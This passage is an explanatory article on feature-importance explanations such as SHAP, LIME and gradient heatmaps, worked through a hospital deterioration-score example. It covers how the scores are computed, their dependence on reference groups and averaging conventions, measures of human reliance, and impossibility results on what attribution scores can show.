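# Feature-importance explanations as information for human decision-makers

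## What the decision-maker is shown

A feature-importance explanation describes how much each input to a prediction system raised or lowered a particular prediction. Developers add these explanations to models that estimate the risk of illness, loan default or reoffending, usually as a short list or bar chart next to the prediction. They are meant to help the decision-maker, the person who sees the model's output and has to act, decide better than with the prediction alone. It is hard to test whether they do, partly because people want several different things from the same explanation.

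### A high score and a worried family

For example, a doctor on a general medical ward might see that the hospital's software has rated one of her patients, an elderly man, at high risk of deteriorating in the next several hours. Two bars beside the score both point towards higher risk, a long one for raised lactate (an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) and a shorter one for age. The man's family has also told her that he is not himself. The model has no input for that remark, so it is private evidence, meaning information that bears on the outcome and that the decision-maker has but the model does not use.

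The patient in this example is invented, but hospitals use displays like this one. Epic, an American vendor of health-record software, supplies hospitals with a Deterioration Index, and Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023) describes its use at one hospital. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It updates every 15 minutes from 31 physiological measures, and the tool shows users how much each measure contributed. Scores run from 0 to 100, and at Stanford a score of 65 triggers an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, according to the cohort study *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*.

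In a chart like the doctor's, the direction of a bar shows the sign of an input's effect, its length shows the size, and the order of the bars shows the ranking. Some displays convert the lengths into percentages. "Lactate 40%" then means that lactate accounts for 40% of the total movement that the method assigns to the inputs, not that the patient has a 40% chance of some outcome. Designers usually print only the top few inputs. Becker's Hospital Review describes a hospital group that texts its most urgent deterioration alerts to the rapid response team with only the primary reason.

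### Kinds of explanation

The doctor's bars are a local explanation, which explains one prediction for one patient. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. One way to produce a global explanation is to shuffle the values of a single input across the dataset and measure how much worse the predictions become. *Annexe 3*, a catalogue of explanation methods from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists this method. Local and global explanations can both be correct even when they differ. Age may matter a great deal across the hospital's patients but add almost nothing to the score of a patient whose age is close to the average.

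Each bar shows an attribution score, the signed number that a method gives to one input for one prediction. The two dominant methods are SHAP, which divides the gap between the prediction and a reference value (typically the average prediction) among the inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near this one case and reports the simple model's weights. Either kind of number can go into the same bar chart, so a reader can easily misinterpret it. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a LIME weight approximates a rate of change, so an important input is one where a small change would move the prediction. A SHAP score is an input's share of the gap, so a long SHAP bar for lactate does not guarantee that a slightly lower lactate would have produced a noticeably lower prediction.

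The type of chart can also add or hide information. A waterfall plot starts at the reference value and lays the bars end to end until they reach the prediction, so the reader can see them add up. A force plot groups the upward contributions on one side of the prediction and the downward ones on the other, as opposing forces. A plain bar chart shows each contribution separately, so the reader has to add them up.

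Heatmaps show the same sort of number as colours over the words of a text or the regions of an image. If the ward's model read nursing notes, a heatmap might shade the word "drowsy".

A counterfactual explanation instead states a change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction. For example, if the patient's lactate had been normal, the score would have stayed below the alert line. One prediction usually has many counterfactuals, and the ICO warns that the chosen set can look arbitrary. A counterfactual describes what the model would have computed from a different lactate value, not how treatment would affect the patient, who may be just as ill after the doctor lowers his lactate.

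### Four things the doctor might want from the bars

A decision-maker who wants to learn how the model reached its score needs the bars to be faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes. Even perfectly faithful bars explain the score rather than the illness, and the two are easy to confuse. In a staff feature from UNC Health (2022), a nurse finds the Deterioration Index helpful for following which way a patient's health is going and "why it might be deteriorating". *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2022) goes further and proposes that a display of the main contributing factors can guide the choice of intervention. That may often work, since some factors, such as lactate, are real signs of trouble. But it requires medical knowledge that the bars do not contain. Age,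 for example, contributes to the score but cannot be treated.

Whether the bars help a doctor **spot an error** depends on the kind of error. If the lactate result came from another patient's blood sample, a long lactate bar draws the doctor's attention to the faulty number. It is much harder to tell from the bars that a prediction made from correct inputs is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer, and that feature importance rarely does. The paper contrasts this with a maze, where a program draws a route to the exit and anyone can check it by tracing the line. Now suppose a film review starts by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model classifies the review as positive, and a heatmap highlights the praise. The highlighting looks reasonable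 because those words are favourable, even though the classification is wrong.

Fok and Weld grant an exception for explanations that expose a blatant fault, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark on the scan outside the lung. Even then, the diagnosis might happen to be right, and the doctor still has to work out the case from the beginning.

The doctor needs to know **which evidence is already in the score** to decide how much weight the family's worry should add. Two bars are a poor guide, because an input with no bar may be missing from the model, may have contributed little, or may have been cut by the designer to save space. An input list, which names the variables the model uses, would serve her better here, although it has no weights. Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021), a tip sheet for clinicians, contains something close to one.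 It lists age, recent vital signs and laboratory results, supplemental oxygen, the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside measure of consciousness) and the clinician's neurological assessment.

Because of the last two items, the score may already reflect part of what the worried family noticed. Such a model has no field for the remark "he is not himself", but if the man has become confused, a nurse may have recorded that in the coma scale. Other models use more of what staff regard as their own judgement. The CONCERN early warning system, described in the trial protocol *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, treats increased surveillance by nurses as a sign that they are worried. A doctor who adds "and the nurses keep checking on him" to a CONCERN score could be adding information that the score already includes.

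*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) cites field research in which decision-makers often did not know which information only they had. The resulting error is double counting, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models as treating partly overlapping signals as independent.

The doctor may have to justify calling the intensive care team to a colleague, the family or a later inquiry, and in some settings the law also has requirements for such explanations. Feature-importance bars give her something to point to. Stanford valued them partly for helping clinicians reach a shared view of a patient's risk. In interviews, physicians there often complained that they learned nothing new from the model. The project team replied that the alert still got doctors and nurses to carry out tasks that physicians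 had been leaving undone. A display can evidently be useful to a hospital without giving the doctor new information about her patient.

Whether an explanation works depends on what it is for, because a display that serves one of these uses can fail another. Faithful bars for the top two inputs describe part of the model's arithmetic well, but the doctor still has to guess about the coma scale. A colleague may be satisfied by bars that misdescribe the model if they happen to show respectable clinical signs. Fok and Weld point out that an unfaithful explanation could in principle still help a person check an answer, much as people find a solution by intuition and then construct a sound argument for it.

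### Relying on the score

Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong. Suppose the man's lactate is high for a harmless reason and he is stable, but the doctor moves him to intensive care because of the score. It would also be overreliance if a low score led her to set aside the family's worry and he collapsed overnight. Underreliance is rejecting the model when it is right. For example, the score is high, but the doctor goes on to the next bed because the man looks comfortable, and he deteriorates.

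Fok and Weld object that both definitions judge a decision by its outcome. Suppose two loan applicants with identical files get the same prediction, and one repays while the other defaults. Under these definitions, a lender who treated them alike relied on the model properly in one case and improperly in the other. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the person followed the model when it could be *expected* to do better than the person. Their objection is especially strong for risk scores. At Stanford's alert threshold, about one flagged patient in five went on to need the rapid response team, a resuscitation team or intensive care within 6 to 18 hours. Judged by outcome, a nurse who responded to every alert would have "over-relied" about four times out of five. But she may have been right to respond every time, since the response was a short meeting about the patient.

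Complementarity is a standard for the pair: person and model together do better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the usual formal version. Write $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_{HAI}$ for the errors that the person, the model and the two together make over the same set of cases. There is complementarity when

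$$L_{HAI} < \min\{L_H, L_{AI}\}.$$

On the ward, complementarity would require the doctor with the score to make fewer mistakes than she makes without it, and fewer than the hospital would make by acting on the score automatically. The family's remark is one reason to think she could, since she can use it to correct the model. Ferrario and colleagues warn that nobody can observe complementarity at the bedside, because calculating it requires the true outcomes. They also warn that it is only relative, so a bad doctor and a bad model qualify if they make slightly fewer mistakes together than either makes alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, apply the term to any case where the person and the model together do better than the model alone, which is easier to achieve. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a finer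 measure, based on how far the pair's actual decisions fell short of the best payoff they could have attained.

Two people can agree with a model equally often but differ widely in how many decisions they get right. Suppose a model is right on eight of twelve loan applications, the proportion used in the worked example in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022). Two people each follow eight of the twelve recommendations. One follows the eight correct recommendations and overrides the four mistakes, getting all twelve decisions right. The other follows all four mistakes and overrides four correct recommendations, getting only four right.

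Agreeing with a model more often can make people more accurate without improving their judgement. If a model is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases, as in an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a person who follows 70% of its recommendations at random makes 58% correct decisions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Following 90% at random gives 66%. Colourful bars that make this person more compliant will therefore look successful, although the person still can't tell good recommendations from bad ones. Following every recommendation would give 70%, but the person would then contribute nothing. If the model were less accurate than its user, bars that increased compliance would lower accuracy.

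*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight reported how often people agreed with the model, and eight reported how often people switched their answer towards it, but neither measure shows whether they were right to do so. Researchers often address this by recording each person's own decision before showing the model's recommendation. They can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to a correct recommendation, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite a wrong one. The second count matters most for the doctor with private evidence.

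### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A mathematical proof can establish what a method must do, or can never do, for every model that meets the stated conditions. It does not show how often real hospital models meet those conditions, or whether a doctor would act differently when the models do.

Computer tests come closer to practice. A researcher can build a model whose workings are known in advance and check whether the attribution scores recover them, or remove the supposedly important inputs and see whether the prediction changes. These tests measure faithfulness on particular models and data, but no one reads the explanations. Most of the field has gone little further. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm a test with people in 128 of them,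 or 0.7%. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed some papers with such tests, but they calculate that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%.

In a reading study, people look at an explanation and answer questions about it. Collaris and colleagues showed charts of house-price predictions to 546 people across two experiments and asked which features mattered most, which raised or lowered the price, and how the contributions combined. Such questions can reveal that a chart is misleading, but not whether reading a chart correctly would help someone make a better offer on the house.

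To learn whether an explanation changes decisions, researchers need a decision experiment, in which they randomly assign some people to see the prediction with the explanation and others to see the prediction alone. The second group is essential because if the comparison is with people who had no model at all, any benefit may come entirely from the prediction. A good experiment can show that the explanation made decisions better or worse for those participants on that task, but the result may not hold on a hospital ward. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated model. If participants see only the model's inputs, the experiment also doesn't test how people use information the model lacks, such as the family's worry.

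Field observation covers real doctors, patients and families, but hospitals change many things at once. Stanford introduced a score, an alert, a structured conversation between nurses and physicians, and a documentation requirement as one package. If patients do better afterwards, the cause may be the package or other changes in the hospital over the same months, and researchers cannot tell from that result what the feature-importance bars contributed. To find out, a hospital would have to run the same workflow with the bars on some screens and not on others.

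## How the scores are calculated and what they mean

What the doctor can conclude from her two bars depends on how the software calculated them. A real deterioration model has dozens of inputs, but a model with two is enough to show the method and small enough to check by hand. Suppose the ward's model gives each patient risk points by the formula

$$f(A,B) = 10 + 20A + 10B + 20AB.$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the patient's lactate is raised and 0 if it is normal, and $B$ is 1 if the patient is over 75 and 0 otherwise. Everyone starts with 10 points. Raised lactate adds 20 and age over 75 adds 10. A patient with both gets another 20, because in this model raised lactate adds more to the score in patients over 75. Statisticians call this extra amount an interaction. The elderly man has both, so his risk score is 60.

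The software also needs a group of reference patients, whose average prediction is the reference value. Suppose half of them have raised lactate, half are over 75, and the two are independent, meaning that raised lactate is equally common in both age groups. A quarter of the group then falls into each of the four combinations, with risk scores of 10, 20, 30 and 60. The average is 30. The man's score is 30 points higher, and the two bars must add up to that difference.

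### Sharing out the gap

SHAP scores a model's inputs with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. The inputs take the place of the members, and the prediction takes the place of the earnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

The software starts from the average patient, with an expected risk score of 30, and reveals the man's inputs one at a time. If it reveals his lactate first, the expected score rises to 45, because half of the reference patients are over 75 (which would give a score of 60) and half are not (which would give 30). Revealing his age then raises the score to 60. In this order, lactate and age each contribute 15 points.

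In the opposite order, revealing his age takes the expected score from 30 to 40, halfway between 20 and 60. Revealing his lactate then adds the remaining 20. Lactate contributes more in this order because his age has already been revealed, and in this model raised lactate adds 40 points for an old patient but only 20 for a younger one.

Shapley's rule averages over the orders, so lactate gets (15 + 20) / 2 = 17.5 points and age gets (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5. Together they add up to the gap of 30. A display that prints percentages would show 58% for lactate and 42% for age.

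For any number of inputs $n$, the attribution score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs that the software has already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given only those inputs. The term in square brackets is the change in that prediction from revealing input $i$ next. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, as in the example.

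Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the whole gap. Two inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same share. An input that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing. If one game is the sum of two others, each input's share in it is the sum of that input's shares in the other two. Developers often cite this proof as a reason to trust SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that the proof covers only how the gap is divided. Someone must first decide what $v(S)$ means. Different decisions give different attribution scores for the same prediction, and Shapley's proof applies to all of them.

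The formula also takes a lot of computation because it requires $v$ for every subset of the inputs. That means four values for two inputs and more than two billion for the Deterioration Index's 31. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. TreeSHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact answers quickly. KernelSHAP works for any model, but it samples only some of the subsets, so its answers are estimates.

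If a model only adds up weighted inputs, with no interactions, and the software averages over the unknown inputs independently, an input's attribution score is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. In a logistic regression, this holds for the weighted total, which is in log-odds, but not for the probability the model reports. A bar of 0.7 in log-odds means that the input roughly doubles the odds, which could raise one patient's risk from 50% to 67% and another's from 2% to 4%. If a display labels its bars only "contribution", the doctor has to guess the units.

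### What the example shows about reading a bar

The lactate bar is 17.5 points long, but the man's risk score would fall by 40 points, from 60 to 20, if his lactate were normal. The table shows where the difference comes from by giving the attribution scores for all four kinds of patient, measured from the same reference value of 30.

| Patient | Risk score | Lactate's attribution score | Age's attribution score |
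|---|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate, over 75 | 60 | +17.5 | +12.5 |
| Raised lactate, 75 or under | 30 | +12.5 | −12.5 |
| Normal lactate, over 75 | 20 | −17.5 | +7.5 |
| Normal lactate, 75 or under | 10 | −12.5 | −7.5 |

With a normal result, the man would move from the first row to the third. His lactate bar would fall by 35 points, from +17.5 to −17.5, because a normal lactate is better than average and counts in his favour. The other 5 points would come off the age bar, which would shrink from 12.5 to 7.5 although his age is the same. The two bars share the effect of the interaction between age and lactate, so changing one input can alter the other's bar.

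The bars also depend on the reference group, even when the model and the patient stay the same. Suppose the hospital compares the man only with patients over 75, half of whom have raised lactate. Their average score is 40, so the gap is now 20 points, all of it attributed to lactate. Age gets no bar because everyone in the group is also over 75, but his score would still be 30 points lower if he were under 75.

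Both answers are correct. One explains why the man is at higher risk than patients in general, and the other explains why he is at higher risk than other old patients. Attribution scores only explain what separates a prediction from the reference predictions, so *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference group deliberately. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who may want to hear only about things he can change. The lender can compare him with a reference applicant of the same age, which removes age from the explanation. In practice, whoever wrote the software often makes the choice. Sarpong and Commey list the average input, a sample of the training data and an input of all zeros among the common references, though an input of all zeros may not describe any possible patient.

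Percentages don't show the size of the gap. If every number in the model were a tenth as large, the man would be 3 points above average instead of 30, and the display would still print 58% and 42%. The younger patient with raised lactate, in the second row of the table, is a more extreme case. His risk score is exactly 30, the same as the reference value, because the effects of his lactate and age cancel out. Measured as shares of the bars' total length, the display would show 50% for each, which looks like an explanation of an unusual score.

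Manuals and dashboards sometimes rank a model's inputs by the average length of their bars across many patients. In the table, the average is 15 for lactate and 10 for age. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) found that all ten developers they interviewed used such rankings. They warn that an average can hide an input that matters a lot for a few people. It can also suggest an order that does not hold for a particular patient. Lactate ranks above age, for example, but the two bars are equally long for the younger patient with raised lactate.

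### Inputs that go together

Lactate and age were independent in the example, so it was easy to average over an input that the software treated as unknown. Real measurements are usually correlated, and then there are two ways to average.

Suppose the model is now $f = 10 + 40A$, so it uses lactate and ignores age. Suppose also that half of the patients in the reference data have raised lactate and are over 75, while the other half have normal lactate and are younger, so $B$ always equals $A$. The man's risk score is 50 and the reference value is 30, so the gap is 20.

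One convention holds the known inputs fixed and fills in the unknown ones from all the reference patients, whether or not they match the known inputs. If the only known input is that the man is over 75, the chance of raised lactate is still taken to be one in two, so the expected score stays at 30. The other convention conditions on the known inputs, averaging only over reference patients who match them. All the reference patients over 75 have raised lactate, so learning his age alone raises the expected score to 50.

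| Convention | Nothing known | Lactate known | Age known | Both known | Lactate's attribution score | Age's attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging independently | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Conditioning | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same example in other units to argue for averaging independently. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, so finding the effect of one input means changing it and leaving the others alone. If a clerk changed the man's age in the computer, neither the lactate field nor the risk score would change, so an explanation of this model should give age a score of zero. This causal claim is only about the model. The paper distinguishes the patient's true characteristics from the numbers someone enters for him, and its argument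 doesn't depend on how age and lactate are related in the body.

Sundararajan and Najmi add that conditioning can make a fair model look unfair. If a lender deliberately keeps a sensitive characteristic out of its model, the conditional scores could still give that characteristic a long bar. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. It used only three of the ten available inputs, but conditioning gave non-zero attribution scores to the other seven as well. They also point out that when measurements are exact, this patient may share no values with any other patient in the data, so any one value identifies him. Whichever input the software reveals first then closes the whole gap, and every input gets the same attribution score, however the model works.

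One argument for conditioning is that averaging independently can require running the model on patients who don't exist. In this example, it requires a risk score for someone under 75 with raised lactate, and the reference data contain no such person. The model's output for such a case may be arbitrary, because nothing in its training determined it. For example, the models $10 + 40A$, $10 + 40B$ and $10 + 20A + 20B$ give identical predictions for every real patient. Yet averaging independently gives lactate and age scores of 20 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 20 for the second, and 10 and 10 for the third. Conditioning gives 10 and 10 for all three. This also fits Shapley's symmetry property, which *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) states as equal credit for inputs that are equally informative about the prediction.

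*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the right convention depends on the purpose. A rejected borrower wants to know about the model that rejected him, which favours averaging independently. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model, since many could fit the same data, and would rather see credit spread over all the genes that carry the signal, as conditional scores do. Chen and colleagues tested this with real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by independent scores.

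Their loan test is less informative than it looks. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution score. Then they reset up to ten inputs to their average values, in order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The independent ranking produced a much larger fall, but no other ranking could have produced a larger one, because in a logistic regression an input's independent score is exactly the change in log-odds from resetting it to the average. In a model with interactions, the two can differ. In the two-input example, resetting the man's lactate to its average of 0.5 would lower his risk score by 20 points, but lactate's attribution score is 17.5.

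For the ward, averaging independently seems the better default, because the doctor is asking about the model that produced her patient's risk score. With independent averaging, an exact calculation gives non-zero bars only to inputs the model uses. Conditional averaging can give them to other inputs too. Chen and colleagues built a model of five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the conditional explanation, it received credit although the model had never used it. However, the doctor could misinterpret a zero bar under independent averaging. In the example, age has no bar, so she might decide to add the man's age to the risk score herself. That would be a mistake, because in these patients age adds nothing to what the lactate result already shows.

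A hospital would have to ask its vendor which convention a display labelled "SHAP" uses, because the label doesn't specify it. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP by conditioning. Their software approximated that definition by averaging independently, which is simpler to compute, and Janzing and colleagues considered the approximation better than the definition. Sarpong and Commey report that KernelSHAP still averages independently by default, while TreeSHAP offers both that convention and one that follows the splits in the model's trees.

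### LIME, step by step

LIME reports the weights of a simple model that it fits near the case, rather than dividing a gap. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it with the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. The procedure has five steps.

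1. **Perturb.** The software makes many altered copies of the case. For a text it deletes words at random. For a photograph it greys out patches.
2. **Query.** It runs the complex model on every copy and records the predictions.
3. **Weight by nearness.** Copies that closely resemble the original count for more. If $D$ is the distance between a copy and the original, the usual weight is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy loses influence as it becomes less similar.
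4. **Fit.** The software selects a small number of inputs, $K$, and finds the weighted sum of them that best matches the complex model's predictions, with errors on nearby copies counting most.
5. **Report.** It shows the weights from that sum as the explanation.

In the original two-input model, the weights depend heavily on the third step. The man has four possible copies: unaltered (60 points), with normal lactate (20), with a younger age (30) and with both changes (10). If the software counts all four equally, the best-fitting sum gives lactate a weight of 30 and age a weight of 20. If it makes $\sigma$ very small, the copy with both changes hardly counts, and the weights rise to 40 and 30. SHAP gave 17.5 and 12.5 for the same man and model.

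Both LIME fits are imperfect because a straight-line formula cannot reproduce an interaction. The equal-weight fit predicts 55 points for the man himself, 5 fewer than the model gives him. The narrow fit matches the model's score for him, but it predicts −10 points for a patient with neither risk factor, when the model gives 10. The choice of $\sigma$ determines how the error is distributed across patients.

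The person running LIME must therefore choose how to measure distance and how wide to make the neighbourhood. The ICO says it is unclear how best to define the neighbourhood, and that small changes in its scale can produce very different explanations. The person running LIME also chooses how many copies to make, which pieces of the case the software may remove, and how many inputs to report. If only one input were reported ($K = 1$), the doctor would see lactate but not that age mattered too.

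The choice of pieces limits what an explanation can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because every patch is sepia. They also acknowledge that if the model is strongly curved even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing that figure to the user. This figure would be useful on a hospital display, because a chart of LIME weights looks the same whether the fit is good or bad.

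### Gradient heatmaps

For neural networks that process images or text, running the model on thousands of altered copies can be slow. In 2016 LIME needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image classifier. Many heatmaps use gradients instead. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the prediction would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. The software can calculate the gradients for all the pixels in a single backward pass through the network.

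A gradient measures the effect of only very small changes, so it can be zero for an input that matters. If a model's risk score rises with lactate up to some level and then stays flat, a patient far above that level has a lactate gradient of zero, even though lactate is the reason for the high score. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem, called saturation, by moving in small steps from a reference input to the actual one and adding up each input's effects along the way. Like SHAP scores, the results add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction, and they depend just as much on the reference. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If both are 0 in the reference, each input gets a score of one half. If the first input is already 1 in the reference, it gets 0 and the second gets 1. On an X-ray, if the reference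 is an all-black image, a black pixel never gets any colour in the heatmap, even if the model responded to the darkness of that spot.

### What the doctor may and may not say

Suppose the display uses SHAP with independent averaging, the original two-input model and the full reference group. The doctor could then correctly say any of these:

- "The model gave him 60 points, which is 30 more than the average reference patient."
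- "Of those 30 points, Shapley's rule assigns 17.5 to his raised lactate and 12.5 to his age."
- "Compared with these reference patients, his lactate pushed his risk score up, and by more than his age did."
- "The model reads both lactate and age."

With LIME, she could say only that lactate has a larger weight than age in a simple approximation to the model near this patient. With either method, she could not conclude from a missing bar that the model ignores age. Age received a score of 0 when the reference patients were all over 75, even though the model used it.

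Several sentences that sound similar do not follow from the bars.

The bar for lactate doesn't show whether raised lactate is causing the patient to deteriorate. His lactate may be high because he is already deteriorating, and the bar would be the same length either way.

Running the model again with a normal lactate shows that the man's risk score would drop by 40 points, not by the 17.5 points attributed to lactate in the explanation. As with any counterfactual, this result describes the risk score and not the man's recovery.

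Long bars mean that the prediction is far from the reference value, or that large contributions cancel out. They don't measure uncertainty, so it is a mistake to conclude that "the model is confident, because the bars are long" or that "it is 58% sure that lactate is the problem." If a hospital estimated the same formula from a hundred patients or from a hundred thousand, the bars would be identical, although the model based on more patients would deserve far more trust.

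A risk score can be wrong even when the bars in its SHAP chart make medical sense. An ordinary SHAP chart uses Shapley's rule to divide only the prediction among the features, so the bars stay the same even if the patient turns out to be perfectly stable. Shapley's rule can also divide quantities that do depend on outcomes. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the value that a prediction adds to a person's own decisions.

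A bar can still give the doctor a reason for doubt if she has relevant knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of the test messages right. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The weights showed which words the classifier was using, but a person had to recognise that they were irrelevant.

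## Proofs and computer tests of whether the scores describe the model

A doctor who sees a long bar pointing towards higher risk may expect that increasing that input would raise the prediction further. This can be wrong even for a model with a single input. Suppose the input takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and two models, P and Q, turn it into risk points as follows.

| Model | Input = 0 | Input = 1 | Input = 2 | Average |
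|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Q | 70 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

When a model has only one input, that input's attribution score is the whole gap between the prediction and the average. For a patient with the value 1, models P and Q both predict 50 points, which is 10 above their average, so both give the input a score of +10. But if the value rises to 2, P's prediction rises to 70 and Q's drops to 0. The doctor can't tell which model she has from a prediction of 50 and a score of +10.

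Both bars are correct. They compare the patient with the average, which depends on the model's output at all three values, while the doctor is asking only about 1 and 2. If P gave 30 points at 0, the average would rise to 50 and the bar would be 0. If it gave 60 points at 0, the bar would be −10. In all three versions of P, moving from 1 to 2 raises the prediction from 50 to 70.

### The impossibility theorem

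Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that much larger models have the same problem. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference value. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

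The theorem also makes one assumption about the data and one about the model. The input must be able to vary around the patient's value, and some of the reference cases must lie outside the range the user is asking about. If the reference is the training data, one such case is enough. The family of possible models must include models that behave in any way the user wants to test near the patient's value and are piecewise linear (made up of straight-line segments) elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition. The proof is for continuous inputs, though the paper notes that it would also work for discrete inputs with more than a few values.

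Suppose the doctor wants to know whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction, and she has some rule for guessing the answer from the attribution score. P and Q have the same score, so her rule must treat them alike. If it answers "raise" with probability $p$, it is right about P with probability $p$ and right about Q with probability $1-p$. The two chances add up to 1, just as they would if she ignored the bar and tossed a coin. The theorem guarantees a pair like P and Q for any patient and any two patterns of local behaviour, so for every rule

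$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

where the two terms are the rule's chances of being right about the least favourable model of each kind.

This also applies to whether the model responds to an input at all. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials for taking Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. The theorem shows only that the scores could not establish this conclusion, not that it was false.

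This worst-case result shows that a neural network could represent a model like Q, but not how often training on real data, such as hospital records, produces one. It also doesn't apply to simple additive models. In a logistic regression such as Epic's Deterioration Index, someone who knows that a patient's lactate is above average can tell from its bar whether higher lactate raises or lowers the predicted risk, if the bars are in log-odds and use independent averaging.

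The paper partly addresses how often the score's sign is wrong. For a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve, the sign disagrees with the true direction of the effect in more than a quarter but fewer than half of cases. The sign therefore carries some information for these curves, but a doctor who relied on it would often be wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they moved one input up and down by a tenth of its range and recorded the network's output. They then checked whether the attribution scores predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Simple gradients, a smoothed version called SmoothGrad, and LIME did much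 better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

These tests measure the effects of small changes near the case, which suits LIME and gradients better than SHAP. A poor result for SHAP therefore means that its bars are a poor guide for people deciding which input to change or checking whether the model depends on an irrelevant mark. SHAP may still have divided the gap correctly.

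Scores can also fail to describe simple models when the inputs are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each input cannot represent certain very simple functions of even one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. On the ward, a chart could then show one bar for several related blood results, which would be easier to defend but less informative about each result.

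### Can an irrelevant input outrank a relevant one?

The theorem concerns what would happen if an input changed. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley scores can rank inputs that play no part in a prediction above inputs that determine it.

Their definition of playing a part comes from logic. A set of the patient's inputs is *sufficient* if holding them at his values keeps the model's output the same, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any member would break this guarantee. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

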